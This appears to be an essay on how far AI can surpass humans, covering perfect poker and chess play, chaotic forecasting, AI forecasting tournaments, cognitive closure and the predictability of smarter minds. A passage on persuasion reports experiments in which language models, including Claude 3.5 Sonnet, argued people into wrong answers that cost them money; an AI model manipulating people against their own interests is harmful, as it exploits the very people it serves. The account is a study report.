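Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a form of poker for two players with fixed bet sizes. Since neither player can see the other's cards, a perfect strategy has to include bluffs and vary them at random so that the opponent can't exploit a pattern. No opponent can beat a perfect strategy on average if the players take turns as dealer.

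*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program whose play is extremely close to perfect. The researchers produced it in 2014 by making an algorithm play against itself. For each action available at every decision point, the algorithm kept a running total of how much better it would have done by always choosing that action, and it then favoured the actions with the highest totals. The computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for more than two months.

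An opponent designed specifically to beat Cepheus would win, on average, about a thousandth of a big blind per game (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). This advantage is so small compared with the effect of luck that someone who played the ideal counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind.

| Player | Average loss per game to Cepheus |
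|---|---|
| All visitors to the Cepheus website | 170 |
| Top fifth of visitors who played at least 500 games | 87 |
| Polaris, a 2007 program | 26 |
| Polaris, the 2008 version | 22 |
| Hyperborean, a 2011 program | 8 |

Polaris narrowly lost a match against professionals in 2007 and narrowly won one in 2008. If those professionals were about as strong as Polaris, they too would have lost roughly 20 to 30 units per game to perfect play. This estimate is rough because luck could have affected such close matches. By comparison, someone who folded every hand would lose up to 750 units per game, and a professional hopes to win about 50 from a weaker player. The best humans therefore had little room to improve.

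But the same research shows there is also room to improve by exploiting a particular player's weaknesses. An opponent designed to exploit the 2008 version of Polaris could win 235 units per game, more than ten times what Cepheus wins. Cepheus plays safely against everyone and doesn't look for such weaknesses. Bowling and colleagues found that top programs beat one another by tiny margins even when some were far easier to exploit than others. Close results between strong players, human or machine, can therefore hide large flaws that nobody has yet learned to exploit, as happened with KataGo in Go.

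### Chess

Nobody knows what perfect chess looks like, so we can only compare the best humans with the best programs. That comparison gives a minimum for how much better than the best humans it is possible to play.

In December 2026, Magnus Carlsen had the highest Elo rating of any human, 2804, which put him 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura (ChessBase, *FIDE ratings*, 2026). Stockfish 19, the strongest version of the free chess program Stockfish released so far, has a rating of 3905 on the list in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess* (Pohl, 2026). The gap of 1,101 points would mean odds of more than 500 to 1 in Stockfish's favor.

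That subtraction is a common mistake. Elo ratings compare only players who compete in the same pool, and today's engines play one another rather than people. Pohl chose 3905 himself as a fixed point for his list. He warns that no realistic human Elo numbers exist for engines and calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo. The ratings of the previous version, Stockfish 18, show how much a rating depends on the pool. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) gives two ratings, both for games that begin from shuffled positions. Schüle (2026) gives another in *CEGT*.

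| List | Rating of Stockfish 18 | Apparent odds against Carlsen |
|---|---|---|
| Schüle | 3612 | About 100 to 1 |
| Banks, Chess324 | 3829 | About 370 to 1 |
| Pohl | 3875 | About 480 to 1 |
| Banks, FRC | 4093 | About 1,700 to 1 |

A handicap is a better measure because it doesn't require a shared pool of players. In 2020, Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be evenly matched with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the thinking time. If the champion took three minutes over a move, the program would take about a fifth of a second. This was an estimate, not a match result, but programs have become much stronger since. Stockfish 19 alone gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

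Engines may have less room to improve than these gains suggest. Most experts believe that perfect chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it. Pohl chooses openings to make draws less likely, yet 63 per cent of the 27,000 games on his list were drawn, and Black won only 40. Suppose an engine played 100 games from the normal starting position against a perfect opponent, drew 98 and lost two. It would score 49 per cent and be only seven Elo points below perfection. Nobody knows whether Stockfish is that close. But in a game where perfect play leads to a draw, the best players' results against one another can stop improving long before they stop making mistakes.

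### Go

Go players measure differences in skill in handicap stones, which are extra moves that the weaker player gets at the start. Before programs surpassed them, professionals usually guessed that they would need two to four stones against a perfect player, sometimes called the god of Go.

In January 2018, Fine Art, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave the champion Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and won in 77 moves. In his retirement match in December 2019, Lee Sedol played two games with a two-stone handicap against the Korean program HanDol and won one of them. Top professionals therefore seem to need at least two stones against strong programs, and perhaps three against today's best.

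Go professionals need about as many handicap stones against the best programs as they once thought they would need against perfect play. Either the programs are already close to perfect, or the professionals guessed too low. The second seems more likely, because they based their guesses on the mistakes they could recognise, and KataGo's strange defeats show that strong programs still make serious mistakes.

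### Pinball

In some tasks, the world limits how well any player can do. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball bounces between three round discs on a flat, frictionless board. The player tries to keep the ball between the discs for as many bounces as possible.

The geometry is simple, but any error in aiming grows quickly. Two paths that reach a disc a tiny distance apart hit its curved surface at slightly different angles, so they spread apart as they leave. If the discs have a radius *R* and the gap between them is *L*, the paths will be at least 2*L*/*R* times as far apart when they reach the next disc. For discs with a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

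After 12 bounces, an initial error the width of an atom has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball aimed at the centre of a disc could miss it completely.

Better measurement extends the prediction by only a few bounces. An initial error of a tenth of a millimetre grows larger than the radius of a disc after four bounces. Making the error a thousand times smaller delays this to eight bounces, and making it a thousand times smaller again, down to the width of an atom, delays it to 12. Quantum mechanics prevents any further gain, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. A superintelligence with excellent cameras might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but nobody could predict the thirteenth.

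Yet some people are much better at real pinball than others. According to Heninger, professionals avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Someone who can't predict a chaotic process may still avoid it, so a limit on prediction doesn't always limit success by the same amount.

### Hurricanes

Weather is also chaotic, but AI has improved hurricane forecasts a great deal. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported tests of a new model on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its five-day predictions of a storm's position were, on average, 140 kilometres closer to the actual position than those of the leading European system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. They were about as accurate as the European system's predictions for three and a half days ahead, and a gain of a day and a half had typically taken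 more than a decade.

Heninger's pinball follows rules that we know exactly, so every error comes from measurement. In hurricane forecasting, some of the error also came from the simulations, which can only approximate clouds, rain and the exchange of heat with the sea. DeepMind's model learned from decades of weather records and nearly 5,000 past storms, and it reduced these simulation errors without needing perfect measurements.

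Forecasts of even a chaotic system can therefore improve a lot, as long as current ones fall well short of the limit that chaos imposes. We can't infer how close people are to that limit now just from knowing that the system is unpredictable in the long run.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already near the limit at many important tasks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that chess gives a misleading impression of how far AI can surpass us. Chess rewards rapid calculation, and people calculate slowly. Few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build specialised tools and remain in charge of the whole system.

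Elsewhere, they expect a large "irreducible error", meaning mistakes nobody can avoid because the events are partly random. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

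Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. That claim is hard to test, because people with access to an AI can always copy its answer. Their two predictions avoid this problem by allowing people only simple tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't say exactly how much advantage would count as meaningful, because they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience or a tendency to state probabilities too high or too low.

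### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting has become a good test of the argument. Scott Alexander describes results through summer 2026 in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten. The strongest systems combine a leading language model with software that guides it through a long research process.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring 2026 cup, humans finished first and second, and a system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, Preseen's system had fallen to 40th, while two humans and two other AI systems were in the top ten for a second time.

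Metaculus also compares AI systems with a group of top professional forecasters. Alexander used its data to estimate that the best systems would score about 31 by July 2026, compared with 36 for the professionals. If AI gained about 0.9 points a month, it would match the professionals around the end of 2026.

Luck makes a tournament of this size hard to interpret. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose that each of fifty events has a 70 per cent chance of happening. An ideal forecaster who always says 70 per cent will average 0.21, and one who always says 60 per cent will average 0.22. The ideal forecaster gives the better probability on every question but will still finish behind in about 22 per cent of such tournaments. Reducing that to 5 per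 cent would take more than 200 questions.

In this example, nearly all of the ideal forecaster's score is unavoidable given what that forecaster knows, which seems to support Narayanan and Kapoor. But a forecaster who knows more can have less unavoidable error. Suppose one can tell that 60 per cent of these events have a 90 per cent chance of happening and the rest have a 40 per cent chance. The overall average is still 70 per cent, but this forecaster's score falls to 0.15, because part of what looked like chance was missing information. We can't learn from even the best humans' scores how much more information a better mind might find in the same newspapers and statistics.

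*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already false or soon will be. The summer's results don't show that the forecasting prediction, at least, is already false. AI had roughly caught up with the best humans, which is compatible with the prediction. Alexander, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things, writes that he has found no decisive refutation of their forecasting prediction. He thinks we will have a good idea who is right within a year, based on whether AI levels off near the best humans or keeps improving.

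If it does level off, the cause may be a shortage of evidence, which would hold back any mind, rather than a limit on intelligence.

In finance, AI may already be ahead of human forecasters. Preseen's system beat every human in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. AI is also much faster and cheaper. One company's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds would become half as common in the United States by 2040. Its answer was 7 per cent, within a human expert's range of 5 to 10 per cent. A team of human experts can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars to research such a question.

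### Persuasion

Experiments on persuasion usually ask people to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and education, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such tests reveal little about whether AI could persuade someone to do something harmful. They give little more weight to tests in which people donate a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway.

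Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in another 2025 experiment, with 1,242 participants. People answered quiz questions for money while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human persuaders could earn a bonus if they succeeded. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, which would cost the quiz taker money, the quiz taker chose it about 46 per cent of the time with Claude and about 35 per cent with a human.

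An 11-point advantage is meaningful, and it came from a model that is now far behind the best. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about trained humans, such as negotiators or con artists. The stakes were also small, and quiz takers who didn't know the answer had little reason to resist, unlike people being asked to hand over their savings. The experiment counts against the idea that ordinary people are near the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't settle whether the prediction is right.

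### When a small advantage matters

Even if we knew how far it is possible to surpass the best humans in every skill, we would not know how much difference that could make. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. A small advantage in skill can bring a great deal of power or almost none.

In poker, a small advantage can grow over many games. Cepheus wins only 22 thousandths of a big blind per game from the 2008 version of Polaris. Luck typically moves the result of a single game by about five big blinds, so the two programs look equal over a short match.

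| Games played | Chance that Cepheus is ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.99% |

An advantage too small to notice in an evening would almost certainly produce a profit over a million such bets. Markets offer a similar opportunity. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a website where people bet on future events. When Alexander asked whether it could do the same again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. Success in a contest depends on being better than one's opponents, so the advantage disappears once they catch up, even if everyone is still far from perfect.

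In other contests, the winner gets everything. If two companies bid for a contract and the client chooses the slightly better design, the other company gets nothing.

Outside contests, small improvements often change nothing. A couple who will move their wedding indoors if the chance of rain is above 50 per cent will do the same thing whether the forecast is 80 or 85 per cent. Large improvements can matter just as little. Stockfish is far better at chess than Carlsen, but this has had little effect on anyone who doesn't play. An advantage can matter a great deal without any opponent, though, if many people depend on the same answer. An extra day and a half of warning before a hurricane may give a coastal hospital time to move its patients.

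## Are there ideas that no human could understand?

Better forecasts and stronger chess are improvements on things people already do. A mind above the human level might surpass us only in this way, thinking faster and more accurately but having thoughts we could follow once it explained them. Or it might have some thoughts we could never understand, just as a chimpanzee can't understand algebra.

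### Minds with built-in limits

The philosopher Colin McGinn named the second possibility *cognitive closure* in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat can't, but presumably no monkey could grasp what an electron is. Electrons still exist, just as ultraviolet light exists even though we can't see it.

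McGinn imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind could never think of atoms, because it can't perceive them. It might notice that water freezes and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer, even though the answer is ordinary.

He thinks people are in this position about consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how nerve cells produce experience, but that we can't discover it. Introspection doesn't reveal it, because it shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Studying the brain won't reveal it either, because observation only turns up more physical structure. He also argues that a full theory of how a bat's brain produces its sonar experiences would seem to tell us what those experiences are like. But people can only form concepts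 of the kinds of experience they have, so that theory must be out of reach too. A critic could deny that the theory would have to tell us what the experiences are like. A scientist born blind, for example, can learn enough about colour vision to predict which lights will look the same to other people.

McGinn credits the general idea to Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor. Chomsky, a linguist, divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. He thinks that anyone who accepts modern biology must accept that there are mysteries, since the mental faculty we use for science evolved like any other. Fodor, a philosopher, argued that every finite thinking system has built-in structure that limits what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (quoted in Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020, *The end of science?*).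 His argument doesn't rely on evolution. If he is right, a superintelligence would have blind spots too, though not necessarily the same ones as ours.

However, a machine with a fixed structure can still do many different things. An adding machine can only add, but a computer, whose circuits are just as fixed, can run any program that fits in its memory. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals' minds may be like the adding machine and ours like the computer.

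### Wolpert's dog

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, suspects his dog can't imagine that its food tin is made of processed rock, or that the white lines in the sky come from machines made of the same material. In an essay excerpted by the institute, he asks whether the dog could ever know that such ideas exist.

A longer version of the essay, *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022), extends the question to people. Wolpert notes that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't answer questions about the universe and doesn't know what a question is. He asks whether there are other mental tools, as basic as questions and answers, that we need to understand reality and will never have. He isn't asking about ordinary ignorance, such as how many cells a particular dinosaur had, or about the unprovable truths that Gödel discovered, because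 in those cases we can at least describe what we don't know.

One of his arguments for human limits is that, as far as we know, none of the billions of other species that have ever lived could fully understand physical reality, so by a simple rule of probability it is overwhelmingly likely that we can't either. But the same reasoning would imply that humans can't write, since no other species can. The rule works only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and humans plainly differ from other species in intellectual matters.

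The dog is better evidence. It shows that a fairly capable mind can lack whole subjects without noticing that anything is missing.

### Does mathematics share the limits of language?

Wolpert argues that mathematics, which people often turn to when they can't imagine something, may be just as limited as they are. Every mathematical statement, such as 1 + 1 = 2, is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite series of such statements. Physics has the same form because physicists write their theories in mathematics. Human language also has this form, and our ancestors developed it for purposes such as boasting about a hunt. He thinks it would be remarkable luck if this one form could express everything there is. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also believe that scent trails could express everything. Wolpert finds it at least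 as plausible that our strings of symbols capture only a small part of reality and that we can't conceive of the rest.

In any one language, almost all real numbers have no description that picks them out. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and we can put all finite strings in one endless list, starting with the shortest. But Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no list can include every real number (roughly, every number you can write as an endless decimal). This doesn't seem to deprive us of any ideas, because no rule that the language can state produces the digits of such a number, so knowing the number would mean having endless data rather than a new concept.

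Finite strings can also express far more than scent trails can. An ant can't translate English into scent, though we can describe its trails in English. A string of 0s and 1s can record a photograph or a symphony. Some strings even describe infinite things, as "all the even numbers" does. Wolpert replies that such descriptions only refer to infinite structures, which remain outside our minds. That may be true, but mathematicians have used these descriptions to prove a great deal about infinite structures.

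The restriction to finite strings need not come from how our ancestors talked. If a mind has a finite memory and works in separate steps, as every digital computer does, we could record everything it does in finite strings. A superintelligence running on a digital computer would be under the same restriction as we are, so the restriction gives us no reason to expect its ideas to be beyond ours. To escape it, a mind would have to do something like complete infinitely many steps. Wolpert mentions proposals for computers that could do this, including one that involves rockets travelling ever closer to the speed of light, but nobody has built such a machine or shown that it is possible.

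Wolpert admits that his essay, as a finite string of symbols, may be unable to express the facts that would refute it. He answers that the mere possibility of such facts is no reason to reject his argument. That is fair, but by the same standard, the possibility that some truths can't be expressed by any string of symbols is not enough to justify believing that such truths exist.

He would have a better case if he focused on the length of strings instead of their form, because a finite string can be far too long for anyone to read.

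### Davidson on alien thought

Some philosophers doubt that the idea of a completely alien way of thinking makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson examined the claim that different groups organise the world with different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. He treated two languages as expressing the same scheme if people could translate one into the other. A completely alien scheme would then have to be expressed in a language we couldn't translate at all.

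It is hard to see how we could recognise an idea that no human could understand. Suppose some creatures exchange patterns of coloured light. If nobody can work out what any pattern means, we seem to have no more reason to call the patterns a language than to call them decoration. Davidson agrees with this conclusion but says it needs further argument, because on its own it just assumes that a language must be translatable.

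He also argues that relying on intermediaries would not solve the problem. We might be able to translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians might be able to translate the language of Pluto, even if we could not translate it ourselves. But to know this, we would have to recognise that the Saturnians were translating. Their telling us so would help only if we had already understood them correctly.

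His main argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A scheme completely different from ours would be one whose sentences were mostly true but impossible to translate.
2. We can't understand what it is for the sentences of a language to be true without the idea of translating them.
3. So we can make no sense of such a scheme.

His second step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. According to Tarski, a satisfactory theory of truth for German, stated in English, must imply, for every German sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". The last three words translate the German sentence.

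Davidson gives a different argument about partly alien schemes. If a friend with good eyesight looks at a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, the friend probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can conclude this only because we assume the friend sees the same boat and has mostly true beliefs about it. Interpreting anyone requires assuming a great deal of agreement, so we could never find that someone's concepts were radically unlike ours.

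The argument is weakest where it uses Tarski. His requirement implies that nobody could write a satisfactory English theory of truth for a language that can't be translated into English, but it doesn't follow that speakers of that language say nothing true. We could also have evidence of thought without translation. If creatures flashed coloured lights at one another for a week and then built a bridge that stood up, it would be hard to deny that they had been planning it.

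English also changes. Nobody could have translated a quantum mechanics textbook into the English of 1600 without adding hundreds of terms and teaching people how to use them. If a translator may extend English without limit, then saying that every language is translatable is close to saying that people could learn any concept, which is the claim in dispute.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental level of nine-year-olds. They could never understand many of the truths that we do, and they would be wrong to conclude that reality ended where their concepts did. There could be beings as far above us as we are above these people. We can make sense of this without knowing what those beings know, because general ideas such as existence and truth apply to more than we can describe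 in detail.

In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Terence Rajivan Edward (2009) argues that Nagel's reply explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp but leaves Davidson's argument from Tarski unanswered. The comparison with children is also weak because we can name what the nine-year-olds are missing, since we have it ourselves, but we can't name anything that we are missing. Someone could therefore accept everything Nagel says about the children and still think that normal adults have passed a threshold beyond which they can understand anything.

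Edward's own example suggests that Davidson and Nagel could both be right. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The other player could have forced checkmate in four moves, and both players use the board to try to explain how. The child knows every word they use but can't follow the explanation, and tests show that explanations this complex will always be too hard for the child. Similarly, superior beings might express truths that we could translate into English, as Davidson requires, but that no English speaker could understand.

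Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Anyone can replay the moves, but even grandmasters can't explain what most of them are for.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, believes that people can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains are just too slow or have too little memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that we lack something no amount of automation could supply, Deutsch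 argues, then he is in effect claiming that part of the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in Greek gods.

The argument draws on Turing's 1936 proof that a single machine can imitate every other computing machine, given instructions and enough time and memory. An old laptop can therefore run any program that a supercomputer can, though far more slowly and perhaps with a lot of extra storage. Deutsch thinks that brains are universal in this sense. He also claims that people are universal explainers, able to create any possible explanation. He guesses that a true AI would be a universal explainer too, in which case it would not differ in kind from a person.

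Deutsch's charge that Rees appeals to the supernatural is unconvincing. McGinn, for example, thinks that consciousness has a natural explanation that people can't grasp. This amounts to a belief in magic only if everything that has an explanation has one that people can grasp, which is what Deutsch has to prove.

He has a better argument from universal computation. Any physical being that could grasp the explanation would presumably do so by computation, and we could run the same computation on our own machines, or even by hand with enough paper.

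The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast challenged Deutsch by asking whether people at the lowest level of literacy could have invented the theory of quantum computing. In one survey, between 21 and 24 per cent of Americans were at that level, at which people can't do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Differences in schooling may explain much of that result, so it doesn't refute Deutsch. But no amount of schooling would overcome some intellectual disabilities, so at least some human brains are not universal explainers in practice.

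### The cost of following every step

Even if a person could do every computation by hand, most would take far too long. The table shows how long a person would need at one step a second, without sleep. Its last row is the earlier example of a clerk copying one second of a computer's work.

| Steps in the computation | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A million | 12 days |
| A billion | 32 years |
| A trillion (10¹²) | 32,000 years |
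| A million billion (10¹⁵) | 32 million years |

An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so the clerk's task would take about 400,000 lifetimes. If the work could be divided perfectly among eight billion people, they would finish in about a day and a half. But none of them would understand the result, because each would have done only about 125,000 of the steps.

A person can carry out steps without understanding them. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and he understands neither the questions nor his answers. A participant in the online discussion of Deutsch says that in kindergarten he could have learned to carry out every basic operation of a computer, but he would have had no idea why he was doing them, and if he had forgotten one, he could not have worked it out again.

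Deutsch would probably agree. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he describes science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and then criticising and testing them. He could reply that machines can do the steps while people look for the explanation, and that a good explanation makes most of the steps unnecessary. For example, 7¹⁰⁰ has 85 digits, but we can find its last digit without working out the rest. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of four, so the last digit is 1.

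That is a good reply where a short explanation exists. In 2016 three computer scientists proved that if you colour every whole number from 1 to 7,825 either red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour will satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². You can avoid this if you stop at 7,824. The question takes a minute to understand, but their proof filled about 200 terabytes, which would take a person about 250,000 years to read without a break. A short proof may exist, but nobody has found one.

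We can't always expect a short proof. Suppose that every provable statement had a proof at most 10¹⁵ times as long as the statement itself. A program could then check whether any given statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. But Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, at least if the axioms are consistent and strong enough for arithmetic. So some provable statements have only longer proofs. Adding axioms can shorten some of these proofs, but the same argument applies to the enlarged set.

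Deutsch might answer that a proof of that length isn't an explanation, and that he only claimed people can understand what is explicable. But if "explicable" means having an explanation short enough for a person to follow, his claim is true by definition. If he allows unlimited time and unlimited additions to the brain, he may well be right, but then his claim is about beings who could do far more than any actual person.

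### Knowing a truth and grasping it

Boudry and colleagues make two distinctions that help settle parts of this dispute. The first is between having an accurate theory of something and grasping it intuitively. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture a tesseract as easily as a cube, but mathematicians can work out its properties. To make a cube, you copy a square, move the copy in a new direction and join each corner to its copy. You make a tesseract from a cube in the same way, so it has twice as many corners as the cube. It has 32 edges, because it has two copies of the cube's 12 edges and a new edge for each of the cube's eight corners.

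| Shape | Dimensions | Corners | Edges | Square faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cube | 3 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Tesseract | 4 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| Ten-dimensional cube | 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 11,520 |

Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet the physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics". Boudry and colleagues quote him to show how far the theory is from everyday intuition, but argue that physicists can still develop a partial feel for it. Experts often know roughly what result to expect before they calculate it, and they build this intuition partly from analogies with familiar things such as waves. One analogy can also build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, where Newton had explained the planets' orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top.

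Two of them, Vlerick and Boudry, had already argued in *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses the two kinds of understanding. McGinn takes our bewilderment about consciousness as a sign that the correct theory is out of reach, but physicists found quantum mechanics even though it bewildered them. This answers that part of McGinn's case well, though his argument about bats doesn't depend on bewilderment.

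Their second distinction is between a bare brain and one with tools. Nobody could model the climate in their head, but scientists can model it with mathematics and computers. Other people help too. Probably no single physicist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists as a group do. Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that human brains, which had evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Physicists now understand it, although human brains have hardly changed since then.

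Boudry and colleagues therefore expect science to slow down gradually rather than stop abruptly. They say that anyone who calls a question a permanent mystery should have to show that no possible combination of tools could bring us closer to an answer. That standard is too high, because nobody can survey every tool that people might invent. The history of science is also a biased sample, because it includes strange ideas that people eventually understood but can't include any that nobody thought of.

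The argument from tools is less reassuring when the tool is more capable than its user. If an AI system worked out a theory and gave us only the theory's predictions, any understanding of the theory would be the system's and not ours.

### Four grades of incomprehensibility

An idea can be beyond us in at least four ways, which the table lists from the most severe to the least.

| Grade | Obstacle | What might overcome it | Real examples |
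|---|---|---|---|
| Unimaginable | No human concept leads to it | A different kind of mind | Perhaps a bat's sonar experiences, but no known theory |
| Unlearnable in a lifetime | It depends on too much other knowledge | Longer lives or faster learning | No clear case |
| Too large to hold in mind | It has too many parts to consider together | A shorter explanation, if there is one | The 200-terabyte proof and the 500-move chess wins |
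| Merely unfamiliar | It conflicts with common sense | Teaching and practice | The Earth's motion, when astronomers first proposed it |

Most ideas that people have called incomprehensible turned out to be merely unfamiliar. Solid objects are mostly empty space, and creatures too small to see can kill us. Both ideas once seemed absurd, but children now learn them at school.

It is harder to find an idea that is unlearnable in a lifetime, because any idea that one person has fully understood is ruled out. Someone who read 50 pages a day for 60 years would finish about 1.1 million pages. If a theory depended on ten million pages that nobody could skip or shorten, no individual could learn it, even if every page was easy. AI systems that read several books in seconds don't have this limit, so they could have ideas of this kind even if a person could learn every concept they used.

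Our only clear examples of unimaginable ideas come from other species. A dog, for example, can't conceive of where its food tin came from. We couldn't describe an idea that no human could conceive of, because describing it would require a concept we lack. Our failure to find such an idea is therefore very weak evidence that there are none.

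## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than one's own?

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence, then tried a similar story about a human. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can easily give a character a faster spaceship, but has to think of any brilliant plans the character makes.

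If you could predict every move the chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, can't predict all its moves. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule doesn't cover games as simple as noughts and crosses, which people can play perfectly.

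In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof only rules out predicting everything correctly, which leaves room for a lot of prediction. Someone who predicted each of an engine's moves with 90 per cent accuracy would get all the moves of a 40-move game right only 1.5 per cent of the time, and a single wrong guess might lose the game. The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. A reader of Arbital's article asks whether we could get Deep Blue's exact moves by running its program on paper. We could, but it would take far too long, as with the clerk who copies a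 computer's work by hand.

### Unsure of the moves, sure of the result

Suppose an amateur plays chess against a strong engine. At every turn she can narrow its choice to three reasonable moves, but she can't tell which is best, so she gives each a one-third chance. Over 40 moves, that leaves about 12 billion billion possible sequences. Yet she gives the engine a 99.9 per cent chance of winning. Her uncertainty is about 63 bits for the moves and only about a hundredth of a bit for the result.

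*Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will succeed. It differs from ignorance because it includes a confident prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

Now suppose her opponent is a program that picks at random from the same three moves. She again gives each move a one-third chance, and she is right to, but she no longer has any reason to expect her opponent to win. If each turn offers one good move and two mistakes, the engine will find the good move nearly every time, while the random program will make about 27 mistakes in 40 moves.

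The same probabilities support different forecasts because they have different causes. The random program really does choose each move with a probability of one-third, while the amateur gives each of the engine's moves one-third because she doesn't know enough about chess to tell which is best. She expects the engine to choose the best move, whichever that is, but her probabilities for the separate moves don't include this expectation. If she could calculate as well as the engine, she would give the best move a probability close to 100 per cent.

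Her reaction to a surprising move should also depend on which opponent she faces. Suppose her opponent gives up its queen for no obvious reason, and in her experience one such sacrifice in 20 is sound. If the opponent is the random program, the chance that this one is sound is still 5 per cent. But if it is an engine that would play the sacrifice 90 per cent of the time when it is sound and 0.1 per cent of the time when it is not, the chance rises to about 98 per cent, and she should start looking for the trap.

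### Goals and past success

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky considers a game between the former world champion Garry Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict single moves, but it does let him predict that Kasparov will win. A win for Mr. G would count against that belief.

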